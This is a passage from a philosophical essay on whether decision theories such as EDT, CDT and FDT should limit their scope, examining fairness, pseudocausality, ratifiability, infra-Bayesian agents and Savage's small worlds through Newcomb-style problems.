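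The lower rungs are more realistic, but theorists have proved less about them. Reinforcement learning and much of economics rest on theories of action, but nobody has a general theory for the bottom rung. One reason is that its question is so broad that the answer may have nothing to do with intelligence. For example, if a flood is coming, the best thing to build may be a boat. Wyeth and Hutter have a similar worry about Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's model of "space-time embedded intelligence". In the model's most extreme version, the agent is just some of the bits in the program that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

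Wyeth also finds the middle rung somewhat arbitrary, since it is unclear why the environment should respond to an agent's policy but not to its program. People cannot rewrite their brains, so a theory of the best program would tell them little beyond what they already know, such as not to drop an anvil on their heads. He recommends starting with a Cartesian theory and correcting it where necessary.

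This is a good defence of using Cartesian models, but it does not require a scope restriction. A theory restricted to Cartesian agents gives no verdict for embedded agents, whereas someone who uses the Cartesian model as an approximation applies it to them too and accepts some error. The error is often negligible. A delivery robot's choice of route may be slight evidence about other robots' routes, but if the correlation is small relative to the stakes, EDT and CDT will still agree. Bell and colleagues likewise think that most real problems are only partly Newcomblike, because most of a car's surroundings respond to its actions, not its policy.

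The approximation is worst when many copies make the same choice. Suppose 1,000 copies of a program each send a request to a busy server, and each cares only about how long its own request takes. Sending the request twice saves a copy 1 second, but every duplicate delays all 1,000 copies by 0.01 seconds. A copy that treats the others as a fixed part of its environment calculates a gain of 0.99 seconds and sends a duplicate. If all the copies reason this way, each saves 1 second and loses 10. If each copy cared about the total delay to all of them, a copy following CDT would not send the duplicate, because it would save 1 second and add 10 seconds of delay. So a designer can sometimes correct for the error by changing the copies' goals rather than their decision theory.

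## Are there weaker restrictions?

A theorist who drops the Cartesian condition to cover copies and predictors still seems to need some limit in its place. For any decision theory T, we can imagine a mind reader who fines people $100 for following T and then offers everyone a choice between $1 and $10. Followers of T take the $10 and end up $90 poorer than they began, while followers of other sensible theories take the $10 and pay no fine. So no theory does best in every problem.

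The argument is sound, but it does not show that T's recommendation was bad. Taking the $10 was the best thing its followers could do, since no choice at that point would have prevented the fine. A theory may be correct and still be bad for the people who follow it. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* imagines a government that tortures everyone who accepts a particular decision theory, and a reader answers that one can invent such a world for any theory.

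T also gives a verdict in the mind reader's problem, so the argument provides no reason to restrict T's scope. The argument does matter to people who defend a theory by pointing out how well its followers do, as one-boxers do when they point to the millions they win, because they have to say which problems count in the comparison.

### Fair problems

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) count only what they call fair problems when judging a decision theory. Their functional decision theory (FDT) treats an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent asks which output would have the best results, given that the output would be the same wherever something computes or accurately models that function, including in a predictor's mind. FDT therefore recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but it still recommends smoking in the smoking gene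 case, because a gene does not model anyone's reasoning.

On one informal definition, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Behaviour here includes what she would do in situations that may not arise. How she reaches her decision must not otherwise affect the outcome.

| Problem | What the payoff depends on | Fair? |
|---|---|---|
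| Newcomb's problem | What she takes, and what the predictor expects her to take | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes | What she takes, and what the predictor expects her to take if she sees the million | Yes |
| A prize for causal decision theorists | Which theory she follows | No |
| A prize for anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which she will never face | What she would do in a different problem | No |

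Causal decision theorists often say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that some problems do. For example, a predictor could reward only agents who always choose the act that comes first in the alphabet, but this would not be an argument for "alphabetical decision theory". Newcomb's predictor, however, rewards players for their predicted choice, whatever theory they hold, so a player who predictably takes one box because her horoscope told her to also gets the million.

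In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the second box if and only if he expects the player to take that box alone when she sees that it is full. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, since she can see what they contain, while FDT recommends taking only the second box when it is full. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) calculates the average winnings when the predictor is right 99% of the time. Players who always take both boxes average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Players who would take only the second box if they saw the million in it, and both boxes otherwise, average $990,010.

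Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem they have been able to construct, but they concede that they have no formal definition of fairness. One of their own examples shows why they need one. Suppose a room contains a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and anyone who does the same as the copy loses. Fiona always loses, while a causal decision theorist may win, even though the payoff depends only on what the player does. Intuitively, one should compare Fiona's result with that of a causal decision theorist who faces a copy of himself, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to make such adjustments in a principled and general way.

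The definition also depends on where one problem ends and another begins. Suppose the agent in the last row of the table will really face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, the prize is $1,000,000, and both predictors are infallible. If today's and tomorrow's decisions count as a single problem, the prize depends only on what she does in that problem, so the problem is fair. FDT then recommends taking both boxes, for a total of $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

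### Is fairness drawn to suit the theory?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that functional decision theory (FDT) is wrong. In one of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than never have existed. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends that he have them. A causal decision theorist with the same father stays childless and is happier.

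A defender of FDT can call this example unfair because it fixes the father's theory as FDT. If each man's father had followed the same theory as his son, the causal decision theorist would probably never have been born. A reader's comment on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* makes this argument and counts having children as the winning choice. But changing the father's theory is the same kind of adjustment that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot yet make in a principled way, and a critic may reasonably suspect that defenders make it whenever FDT loses.

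The suspicion is only partly justified. *Decision Theories*, an introduction posted in 2012, already called Newcomb's problem fair because the outcome depends on the act the predictor foresees and not on the process behind it. So nobody invented the idea to rescue FDT from Schwarz, although the introduction does promote FDT's predecessors. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends fairness by appealing to symmetry. One could develop this by saying that for each world that punishes followers of FDT, another punishes followers of a rival, and the two cancel out if they are equally likely.

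That argument is about which problems an agent should expect to face. S. A. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, notes that someone choosing a theory to program into an AI can dismiss a problem the AI would never face. Someone proposing a theory of ideal rationality can't dismiss a problem for that reason.

In *A critique of functional decision theory*, MacAskill (2019) accepts a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which forbids an agent from choosing an option that she knows for certain to be worse than another. FDT violates this principle even in fair problems, so restricting the theory to fair problems does not answer his objection. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer starts a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim, unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer does this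 only if she predicts that the victim would pay, but she wrongly predicts this of 0.09% of people who would refuse. People who would pay always lose $1,000, and people who would refuse lose $900 on average. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even to someone who has received the blackmail letter and will certainly lose $1,000,000 by refusing.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare averages over everyone who might have received a letter. MacAskill compares the options of the person who has received one. The definition of fairness settles which problems count, but not which comparison to make in them. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the two sides are trying to do different things, which seems right. Before the blackmailer makes her prediction, it can be wise to commit to refusing, but that doesn't settle what someone without such a commitment should do once the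 letter arrives.

### Pseudocausality

Pseudocausality is a somewhat stricter condition with an exact definition. It comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, whereas an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single distribution. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result over the set.

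*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* applies this to problems in which what the agent observes may depend on her whole policy. For a problem ν and a policy π, let supp(ν^π) be the set of histories that have a positive probability if she follows π. Let C_π* be the set of histories in which every act is the one that π* would choose. The problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

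if supp(ν^π) ⊆ C_π*, then π is optimal too.

In other words, if a policy π differs from π* only in situations that never arise for someone who follows π, then π is no worse than π*. Every problem that satisfies *acts only* is pseudocausal, because an environment that responds only to acts responds the same way to both policies, so they do equally well.

Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is also pseudocausal. The optimal policy is to take one box. The only other policy is to take both, and anyone who follows it visibly acts differently from a one-boxer.

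The infra-Bayesian agent does not know which policy the predictor expects, so she considers the worst case. If she acts against the prediction, the model treats that branch as a contradiction and gives it no probability, so it adds nothing to her expected loss. Winning $1,000,000 counts as a loss of 0, and winning $1,000 as a loss of 1.

| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both | Worst case |
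|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 1 |

She therefore takes one box. To some extent, the modeller builds in this answer by making contradictions harmless, since the agent does not discover for herself that predictions are always right. But the same rule does not give the best policy in every problem.

It fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. There, a policy has to specify what the player does if the second box is empty and what she does if it is full.

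| If empty | If full | What she sees | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes one | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both | Takes one | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| Takes one | Takes both | Empty box | $0 |
| Takes both | Takes both | Empty box | $1,000 |

The player who always takes both and the one who takes both only if the box is empty differ only in what they do on seeing a full box. The first player never sees a full box, yet she gets $999,000 less. A similar comparison holds between the other optimal policy, always taking one box, and the policy in the third row. Neither optimal policy meets the definition, so the problem is not pseudocausal.

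The infra-Bayesian agent can go wrong here. Suppose her policy is to take one box if it is full and both if it is empty. In the worst case, the predictor expects her always to take both, so she finds an empty box and takes both. Nothing she does contradicts the prediction, and she gets $1,000. A policy of always taking both has the same worst case, so she is indifferent between a policy that earns $1 million and one that earns $1,000.

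A small amount of noise restores pseudocausality. Suppose the predictor fills the box 1% of the time even for players who would take both. In each round, a player who would take one box on seeing it full has a 1% chance of contradicting the prediction that she would take both. The probability that she has not yet done so is 0.99ⁿ after n rounds, or about 37% after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. Over enough rounds, the optimal policy looks better to her.

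*Formalizing Newcombian Problems* contains a general theorem about repeated problems. If the problem is pseudocausal, the agent's optimal loss in the infra-Bayesian model approaches the lowest loss possible in the actual problem as she gives more weight to later rounds. Policies that are optimal in the model in this limit are also optimal in the actual problem.

Pseudocausality admits some strange cases, including XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On heads he asks the agent for $100. On tails he gives her $10,000 if and only if she would have paid on heads. An agent who would pay gains $4,950 on average (0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100), but under both CDT and EDT, an agent who has seen heads should refuse. The problem is pseudocausal because an agent who would refuse sees heads half the time, and then visibly refuses.

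One defence of the restriction appeals to what an agent can learn from experience. A learner who always takes both transparent boxes finds one of them empty every time, so it never sees what happens when it leaves the $1,000 beside a full box. It seems harsh to blame it for missing a benefit that depends on its response to something it never sees. However, an agent who knows the rules can work out the benefit without experience, so this defence suits a theory of learning better than a theory of rational choice.

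### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In May 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presented what it called the first working version of such a learner. The program handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. When given a single probability distribution instead of a set, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four test environments.

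In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability p, and a predictor with accuracy α reads p and predicts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The agent's expected reward is

10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p).

This increases with p when 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. The agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it, which is the best policy.

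This result is not very informative. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They compared the agent with the calculated optimum but did not run causal or evidential agents on the task, and EDT has the same threshold of 0.55 with these payoffs. They also did not test the transparent version with a perfect predictor, where pseudocausality fails.

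In two other tasks, the agent faces uncertainty but assigns no probabilities to it. In one, the agent chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine because its worst case is better. The paper concedes that a Bayesian agent who thought all the allowed probabilities equally likely would do the same.

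In the other task, one machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better machine also sometimes costs the player 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent does not assign one. Greedy agents choose whichever machine currently looks best, and the others use Thompson sampling. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than it would by following the best policy for someone who knows which world they are in.

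| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Median total regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, starting at 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, starting at 99% | 28.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, starting at 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, starting at 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
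| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, starting at 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, starting at 1% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than Bayesian agents that badly misjudged the risk, but no better than a greedy Bayesian agent that judged it correctly. When the world was probably safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it about 100 times the greedy Bayesian's median regret. These findings about caution are useful, but they do not show how well the agent would cope with the problems that pseudocausality adds to *acts only*, because neither task has a predictor and the machines do not respond to the agent's policy.

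### What may depend on the agent?

These restrictions are easier to compare in a causal graph that gives the agent's decision rule its own node. In the mechanised causal graphs of MacDermott and colleagues, each ordinary variable has a second node for the mechanism that determines its probabilities, given its causes. The mechanism behind an act is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, two paths run from the rule to the payoff, one through the act and the other through the predictor's mechanism and then the prediction.

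As in Demski's network, CDT cuts the arrow into the act and EDT keeps it. MacDermott and his co-authors interpret FDT as updateless, meaning that, like UDT, it evaluates decision rules from the agent's perspective before it observes anything. In FDT's graphs, arrows can represent logical as well as physical dependence.

*Acts only* forbids any path from the rule to the payoff that does not go through the act. Fairness allows such paths, but requires that everything about the agent that affects the payoff do so through her rule. The prize for causal decision theorists violates fairness because an arrow leads from the agent's theory to the payoff without passing through her rule. A graph cannot show whether a problem meets pseudocausality, because that depends on which observations have a probability of zero, and the arrows are the same for a perfect predictor and a slightly unreliable one.

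The graphs also help explain why a prediction should depend on the rule rather than the act. Suppose a player with transparent boxes takes one box if and only if the million is missing. If the predictor has to forecast her actual choice, he is wrong whether or not he fills the box, and the graph contains a loop from prediction to act and back. If he forecasts only what she would do on seeing a full box, he can correctly predict that she would take both. He then leaves the box empty, and she takes only that box.

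Problems involving copies are harder to classify as fair or unfair. Suppose two robots run the same source code in a prisoner's dilemma. In a physical graph, arrows lead from the code to each robot's rule, and changing one robot's rule leaves the other's unchanged. The code can then affect the first robot's payoff without going through that robot's rule, so the problem looks unfair. In a logical graph, changing what the code recommends changes both robots, so the path goes through the rule and the problem is fair. FDT's defenders need the logical graph, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could discover logical dependence by observation and experiment.

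In the table below, each problem meets the restriction in its own row but not the one in the row above. *Acts only*, pseudocausality and fairness form a strict order if one sets aside copies and assumes the agent's beliefs are accurate. Act-state independence and ratifiability concern beliefs, so their places are only approximate. For example, a player who can already see into both transparent boxes meets both conditions, although her problem is not pseudocausal if the predictor is perfect. Death in Damascus is pseudocausal because, without a random device, staying and leaving are equally good policies.

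| Restriction, from strictest to loosest | A problem it newly admits |
|---|---|
| Act-state independence | Whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy |
| *Acts only* | A prisoner's dilemma between two robots of the same design |
| Some pure option is ratifiable | Newcomb's problem |
| Pseudocausality | Death in Damascus |
| Fairness | Transparent boxes with a perfect predictor |
| No restriction | A prize for causal decision theorists |

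## When is a restriction principled, and when is it worth its price?

A restriction that excludes very little can still be arbitrary. A causal decision theorist could exclude Egan's Psychopath Button and nothing else. Her theory would cover almost every decision problem, but nobody would think she had answered Egan. A principled restriction should pass four tests:

- Someone can state it and give a reason for it without mentioning the verdicts it protects.
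- The agent can tell from her own standpoint whether it holds.
- A small breach of it causes only a small error.
- Ordinary changes to a problem, such as a new option or a later choice, do not lead out of the permitted class.

### A reason of its own

If a theorist may exclude each counterexample as it turns up, nothing can count against her theory. She can also make rival theories such as EDT and CDT agree by excluding every problem on which they differ, but nobody can apply that restriction without first working out both answers.

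Act-state independence has a better claim to being principled, because Savage built it into his framework in 1954, fifteen years before Nozick published Newcomb's problem, and so did not adopt it to avoid that problem. *Acts only* is true of chess, whoever is playing. These are good reasons to use the conditions where they hold, but weaker reasons to limit decision theory to those cases, since the designer of a chess program does not claim to have a general theory of rational choice.

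Ratifiability has a more suspicious origin, because Jeffrey introduced it to rescue EDT from Newcomb's problem. But a theorist can adopt a restriction to escape a counterexample and later find a good independent reason for it. Skyrms's theorem about agents who know they will choose well gives the condition some support that does not depend on any particular case. Jeffrey's later claim that Newcomb problems are not decisions would also be an independent reason for a restriction if it were true. Lewis's remark that oracles are very problematic for decision theory is not, because it gives no reason to exclude them beyond the trouble they cause.

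### What the agent can tell

Expected utility theory is for people who do not know everything. If its scope depends on a fact the agent cannot check, she does not know whether to follow it. *Acts only* has this drawback because a poker player, for example, may have no way to find out whether the stranger across the table has studied recordings of her play.

Advice can be correct even if its recipient cannot tell that it applies to her, but it may not help her decide what to do. For example, advice to drink the antidote does not help a patient who does not know which of two bottles holds it.

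Act-state independence does better because it concerns the agent's own probabilities, which already include her doubts about the world. Suppose a player in Newcomb's problem is 99% sure that the predictor is guessing and 1% sure that he is 90% accurate. Taking one box instead of both then raises her probability that the million is there by 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.008. Her 1% suspicion is therefore enough to violate the condition, and it leads EDT to favour one box by $7,000. However, few people can tell by introspection whether a probability would move by 0.008 or not at all, so an agent can check even this condition only roughly.

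To check for ratifiability, the agent has to imagine having decided on each option. Paul can do this in the Psychopath Button case, but it is harder when the evidence is weak, as it is for a driver choosing between two roads.

### Small breaches and high stakes

Real situations rarely meet a condition exactly, so a theorist needs to know what happens when they nearly meet it. With act-state independence, this depends on the payoffs. Suppose the transparent box holds $1,000, as usual, and taking one box instead of both raises the player's probability that the opaque box is full by only 0.0001.

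| Possible prize in the opaque box | Value of the evidence (0.0001 × prize) | EDT's advice |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100 | Both boxes, by $900 |
| $10 million | $1,000 | Indifferent |
| $100 million | $10,000 | One box, by $9,000 |
| $10 billion | $1,000,000 | One box, by $999,000 |

CDT favours taking both boxes by $1,000 in every row. A theorist who ignores the correlation gives harmless advice in the first row, but in the last row, if EDT is right, her advice costs the player almost a million dollars. Even a slight correlation can matter if the stakes are high enough.

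A theorist therefore has to compare the correlation with the payoffs, because requiring it to be small is not enough. By the bound from the proof of agreement, EDT and CDT rank two acts alike whenever CDT's values for them differ by more than 2δR, where δ is the largest shift in probability and R is the range of payoffs. A restriction that requires this margin admits many real decisions that strict independence excludes.

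The tickle defence needs a condition on slips between deciding and acting, which Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, calls symmetric fallibility. In a prisoner's dilemma, it requires that, whatever the other prisoner does, the agent is as likely to decide to confess and end up silent as to decide to stay silent and end up confessing. Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober had argued in 1986 that decision theory becomes less appropriate as this condition fails, and that EDT goes wrong only to the same degree, so its errors don't count against it. Armendt replied that decision theory remains appropriate unless the slips make one act inevitable. He added that even if decision theory were only partly appropriate, EDT would still be failing in problems where decision theory applies to some extent.

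The claim that the error is proportional is doubtful. Suppose a prisoner in van Fraassen's version of the dilemma is sure that both have decided to confess. One time in a million, something stops both of them at once, and nothing ever stops only one. Under EDT, silence is worth −1 and confessing −4, so EDT recommends silence, which is worth about −10 under CDT. Both EDT values would be the same if the two were stopped a thousand times less often.

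Ratifiability is also sensitive to tiny changes. Even the smallest charge for tossing a coin leaves the man in Damascus with no ratifiable option, although with a charge of 1 unit, tossing falls only 1 unit short of the best alternative. A theorist could accept options that fall short by less than some margin, but she would then be judging ratifiability by degrees, as Barnett does, and would have to say how large a shortfall is acceptable.

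### New options and later choices

People often notice another option while deciding, or realise that they will have to choose again later. If either change takes an agent outside a theory's scope, she cannot use the theory to finish deciding.

Act-state independence can fail when someone notices another option. A loan applicant choosing between blue and black ink for her expenses form learns nothing about the lender's decision from either choice. Once she notices that she could also cheat, one of her options is evidence about that decision. *Acts only* is less likely to fail in this way. A chess player who notices a legal move she had overlooked still faces an opponent who can respond only to her moves.

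Restricting a theory's scope causes a different difficulty when a decision depends on a later choice that the theory does not cover. Suppose a player can pay $200,000 to enter the room with Newcomb's boxes, and the predictor, who is 90% accurate, has already made his prediction. Before the fee, entering is worth $900,000 to her if she is sure she will take one box and $101,000 if she is sure she will take both. Whether she should pay therefore depends on what she will do inside, and she cannot use a theory that excludes Newcomb's problem to work out what it would be rational to do there. She can forecast her later choice as she would forecast the weather, but she would then be relying on a forecast of a choice she will make without the theory's guidance.

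Losing an option can cause problems for ratifiability. Armendt discusses an example by Eells and Harper in which a very accurate predictor has forecast only whether the agent will choose C.

| | Predicted C | Predicted A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 5 | 1 |
| Choose B | 2 | 3 |
| Choose C | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable. Eells and Harper therefore think B is the right choice, while Armendt thinks the agent should choose whatever CDT recommends given her current beliefs. If she starts out 40% confident that the predictor foresaw C, CDT recommends C, because it values C at 2.8 and the others at 2.6 each.

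Now suppose B is no longer available. CDT still prefers C to A, but neither is ratifiable, since someone who decides on either expects to do better with the other. A theorist who uses ratifiability only to limit CDT's scope recommends C when B is available but gives no advice when B is removed, even though she had already advised against B. Pure-option ratifiability therefore fails this test.

### Small worlds

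The best-known limit on decision theory is Savage's restriction of his own theory to what he called small worlds, which has nothing to do with predictors. He thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory elsewhere. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, explains that Savage used two proverbs to draw the line. You can always look before you leap in a small world, but in a large one you have to cross some bridges when you come to them.

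Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reconstructs Savage's reasoning. Savage's axioms require an agent's choices to be consistent, but do not require her probabilities to be accurate. He thought consistency was still useful for testing gut feelings. Someone choosing a mortgage, for example, could imagine each course that interest rates might take and ask what she would then believe. If her answers did not fit together, she would revise the ones she trusted least until they did. A single set of starting probabilities would then generate all her answers, and Bayes' rule would only save her the trouble of remembering them. Savage revised his own answers to a puzzle when the economist Maurice Allais showed him that they were inconsistent.

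This procedure works only if the agent can examine every possible future in advance. If something happens that she never considered, she may do better to think again than to update mechanically. Binmore gives the credit crunch of 2007–2008 as an example. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* draws a similar contrast between a manufacturer seeking the can design that uses the least tin and one designing an aircraft's flight control system.

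A restriction can be well motivated and still cause trouble in practice. Savage's is very well motivated, since it follows from what an agent must do before she can use his axioms, but it does less well on the other tests. An agent cannot always tell that she has overlooked an event, and one overlooked event can ruin her. Savage tries to deal with later news and choices by including them all in the original problem, which is impossible in a large world.

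His reason also does little to support the Cartesian and ratifiability conditions. Newcomb's problem has two acts, two predictions and known rules, and the player can examine every possibility before she chooses. Binmore says that a game is a small world almost by definition. The reason does apply to an embedded agent like Emmy, because she is too small to store a full model of her world, but it would apply even if nobody could copy or predict her.

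Binmore also thinks that expected utility theory predicts behaviour reasonably well only if experimenters restrict whom they test as well as which problems they set. One experiment, for instance, screened out participants who could not simplify a lottery whose prizes were other lotteries. Such screening is acceptable when the theory is meant to predict behaviour, but it is harder to justify when the theory is meant to guide people, because those who fail the screening may need advice most.

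### The comparison with physics

Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, suggested another kind of limit, that ordinary decision theory covers only middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones. Pettigrew describes both extremes in a review of her collected essays, *Normal Rationality*. A shopper facing rows of identical soup cans has no reason to prefer one to another. Becoming a parent may change a person's deepest values, which makes it unclear whether she should decide by her present values or her later ones.

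The comparison with Newton's theory, which is still respected even though it fails near the speed of light, holds only in part. Physicists have other theories for the cases where Newton's fails, and can use them to calculate how large its errors are. Relativity implies that Newton's formula for momentum is about 0.5% too low at a tenth of the speed of light, and far more accurate at the speed of an aeroplane. Decision theorists have no agreed theory of Newcomb's problem that they could use in this way. The 2δR bound helps a little, because it limits how far EDT and CDT can disagree whichever of them is right, but it does not show which is right when they do disagree.

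The best defenders of limits accept that they should also say how to decide in the cases they exclude. Ullmann-Margalit recommends second-order decisions, which are decisions about how to decide. For example, the shopper can always take the left-hand can, and a court can presume innocence when the evidence is evenly balanced. For large worlds, *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (Binmore 2016) proposes a separate rule. Suppose an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing white lies between 0 and 2/3, and an agent following Binmore's approach evaluates a bet on white by some average of those two limits.

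A second-order decision about Newcomb's problem would be less neutral than one about soup, because the dispute between the two sides is about whether a player in front of the boxes should still follow a rule that was the best one to adopt before the prediction.

### Models and their domains

Some philosophers now treat theories of rationality as models. Titelbaum (2021), in *Normative Modeling*, counts a domain of applicability among the elements of any model, so a limit on scope needs no special justification. Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, adds that a model's purpose and idealisations together determine its domain. Scientists treat water as a continuous fluid when they study waves, and as a collection of moving particles when they study how ink spreads. Both are good models, though neither is a complete account of water.

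Roussos distinguishes idealisations that leave something out from those that deliberately distort it. *No self-prediction* is naturally of the first kind, since it may mean only that the modeller has not represented the agent's probabilities for her own acts. Act-state independence is a distortion when a modeller applies it to an agent who takes her acts as evidence. Roussos also separates idealisations that make a model manageable from those with a normative motive, such as the requirement that preferences or degrees of belief be transitive. Act-state independence is meant to make the model manageable. Nobody thinks an agent ought to ignore good evidence that two robots of the same design will act alike, so excluding her decision problem from the theory does not show any fault in her.

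Whether an idealisation is harmless depends on its use. The blog post *Idealisations in Economics* repeats Milton Friedman's example of air pressure, which hardly affects how fast a baseball falls from a low height but greatly affects a feather. Similarly, a correlation of 0.0001 is negligible when the opaque box may hold $1 million, but it determines the right choice when the box may hold $10 billion.

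The modelling view has trouble with cases where two models imply incompatible choices. A scientist can switch between two models of water, but a player in Newcomb's problem has to either take one box or take both. She needs to know which model suits her purpose, and here that may be as hard as knowing which theory is right. Beck and Jahn, in *Normative Models and Their Success*, find that philosophers have written a great deal about what makes a model succeed in describing things, but hardly anything about what makes one succeed in guiding people.

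If restrictions are part of modelling, they may also be temporary. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, describes progress in normative decision theory as the removal of idealisations. On this view, Savage reasonably began with act-state independence, and Jeffrey reasonably dropped it. *The End of Decision Theory* goes further and argues that the theory's purpose is to describe an idealised decider, which helps to explain real behaviour, rather than to advise us. If so, a gap in the theory does not deprive anyone of advice it should have given. But a theorist who accepts this loses much of her motive for restricting CDT, since its verdict on the Psychopath Button would no longer be bad advice.

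### Why pay the price?

Restricting a theory's scope yields exact results, but a theorem can state its own conditions without limiting the theory around it. Pythagoras's theorem, for example, applies only to right-angled triangles, though geometry covers other triangles too. The best defence of a restriction is that some theories, such as Savage's or AIXI, cannot be stated without it, so extending them requires a new rule.

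EDT and CDT agree in the cases the restriction permits, so an agent who does not know which theory is correct does not need to find out. But they would agree in those cases without the restriction. The restriction adds a single body of advice that defenders of both theories can endorse and teach, which is a modest benefit.

The strongest argument for restricting a theory's scope is that giving no advice can be better than giving bad advice. If Paul follows CDT's initial recommendation and presses the button, he should then expect a loss of 94.5. If he gets no advice, he will probably refrain, as most people think he should. The argument depends on what people do without advice, so it works well for the Psychopath Button and badly for Newcomb's problem, where Gardner's correspondents split 89 to 37.

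It is also hard to reconcile with the demand for an independent reason. To show that an agent does better without the theory in the excluded cases, a theorist has to know something about the right answers there, and she was not supposed to appeal to those answers. She can avoid this only by arguing more generally that the theory's assumptions fail in those cases and that its advice is therefore unreliable. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the agent's unaided judgement is any more reliable.

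### Why refuse to pay?

An agent has to act even when the theory gives no advice, so the player will still leave with one or both boxes. A defender of the restriction can answer that decision theory is not the only source of guidance, and that having to give an answer does not mean we know the right one. This is fair, but the player may reasonably ask what the other source is and why the theorist has not studied it.

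The excluded cases may also carry high stakes, so they can matter even if they are rare. If one decision in 10,000 is excluded and a mistake in it costs $1 million, the average cost is $100 per decision. Defenders can reply that bad advice also does the most harm when the stakes are high. High stakes therefore make it more important to get these cases right, but they don't show whether the theory would do so.

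An opponent can also exploit a restriction by designing a problem that falls outside the theory's scope. Suppose a salesman wants $500 for a worthless guarantee, and both EDT and CDT recommend that a customer refuse. He then hands her an envelope, which she can keep whether or not she buys, and says he put $1 million in it yesterday if he predicted that she would buy. She hardly believes him, so buying rather than refusing would raise her probability that the money is there by only 0.0001. That adds $100 to the expected value of buying under EDT and nothing under CDT, so both theories still recommend refusing. Under strict act-state independence, however, the theory no longer covers her decision, even though the salesman's story should not have changed it.

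A restriction with a margin solves this version, because CDT ranks refusing above buying by $500 and 2δR is at most $200. But the salesman can raise the promise to $10 million. If her probabilities stay the same, the evidence is worth $1,000, so EDT recommends buying, CDT recommends refusing, and the restricted theory again makes no recommendation.

The defender's best reply is that sensible people grow more suspicious as promises grow larger, and that the customer could have resolved in advance never to deal with such salesmen. The defender could add that, if CDT is right, giving no advice here is better than giving EDT's. These are good points, but they help only a customer who is suspicious enough or made that resolution in time.

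Opponents can exploit the ratifiability condition even more easily. Suppose an agent can take $10 or $5, and a 90% accurate predictor has added $100 to whichever he thinks she will leave. If she decides on the $10, she expects $20 from taking it and $95 from switching. If she decides on the $5, she expects $15 from taking it and $100 from switching. Neither pure option is ratifiable, so a theory restricted to problems with ratifiable pure options cannot recommend the $10 over the $5. Letting her randomise restores a ratifiable option, but Halpern's two-box example showed that a predictor can respond to randomising in a way that removes it.

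### Dominance as a tool

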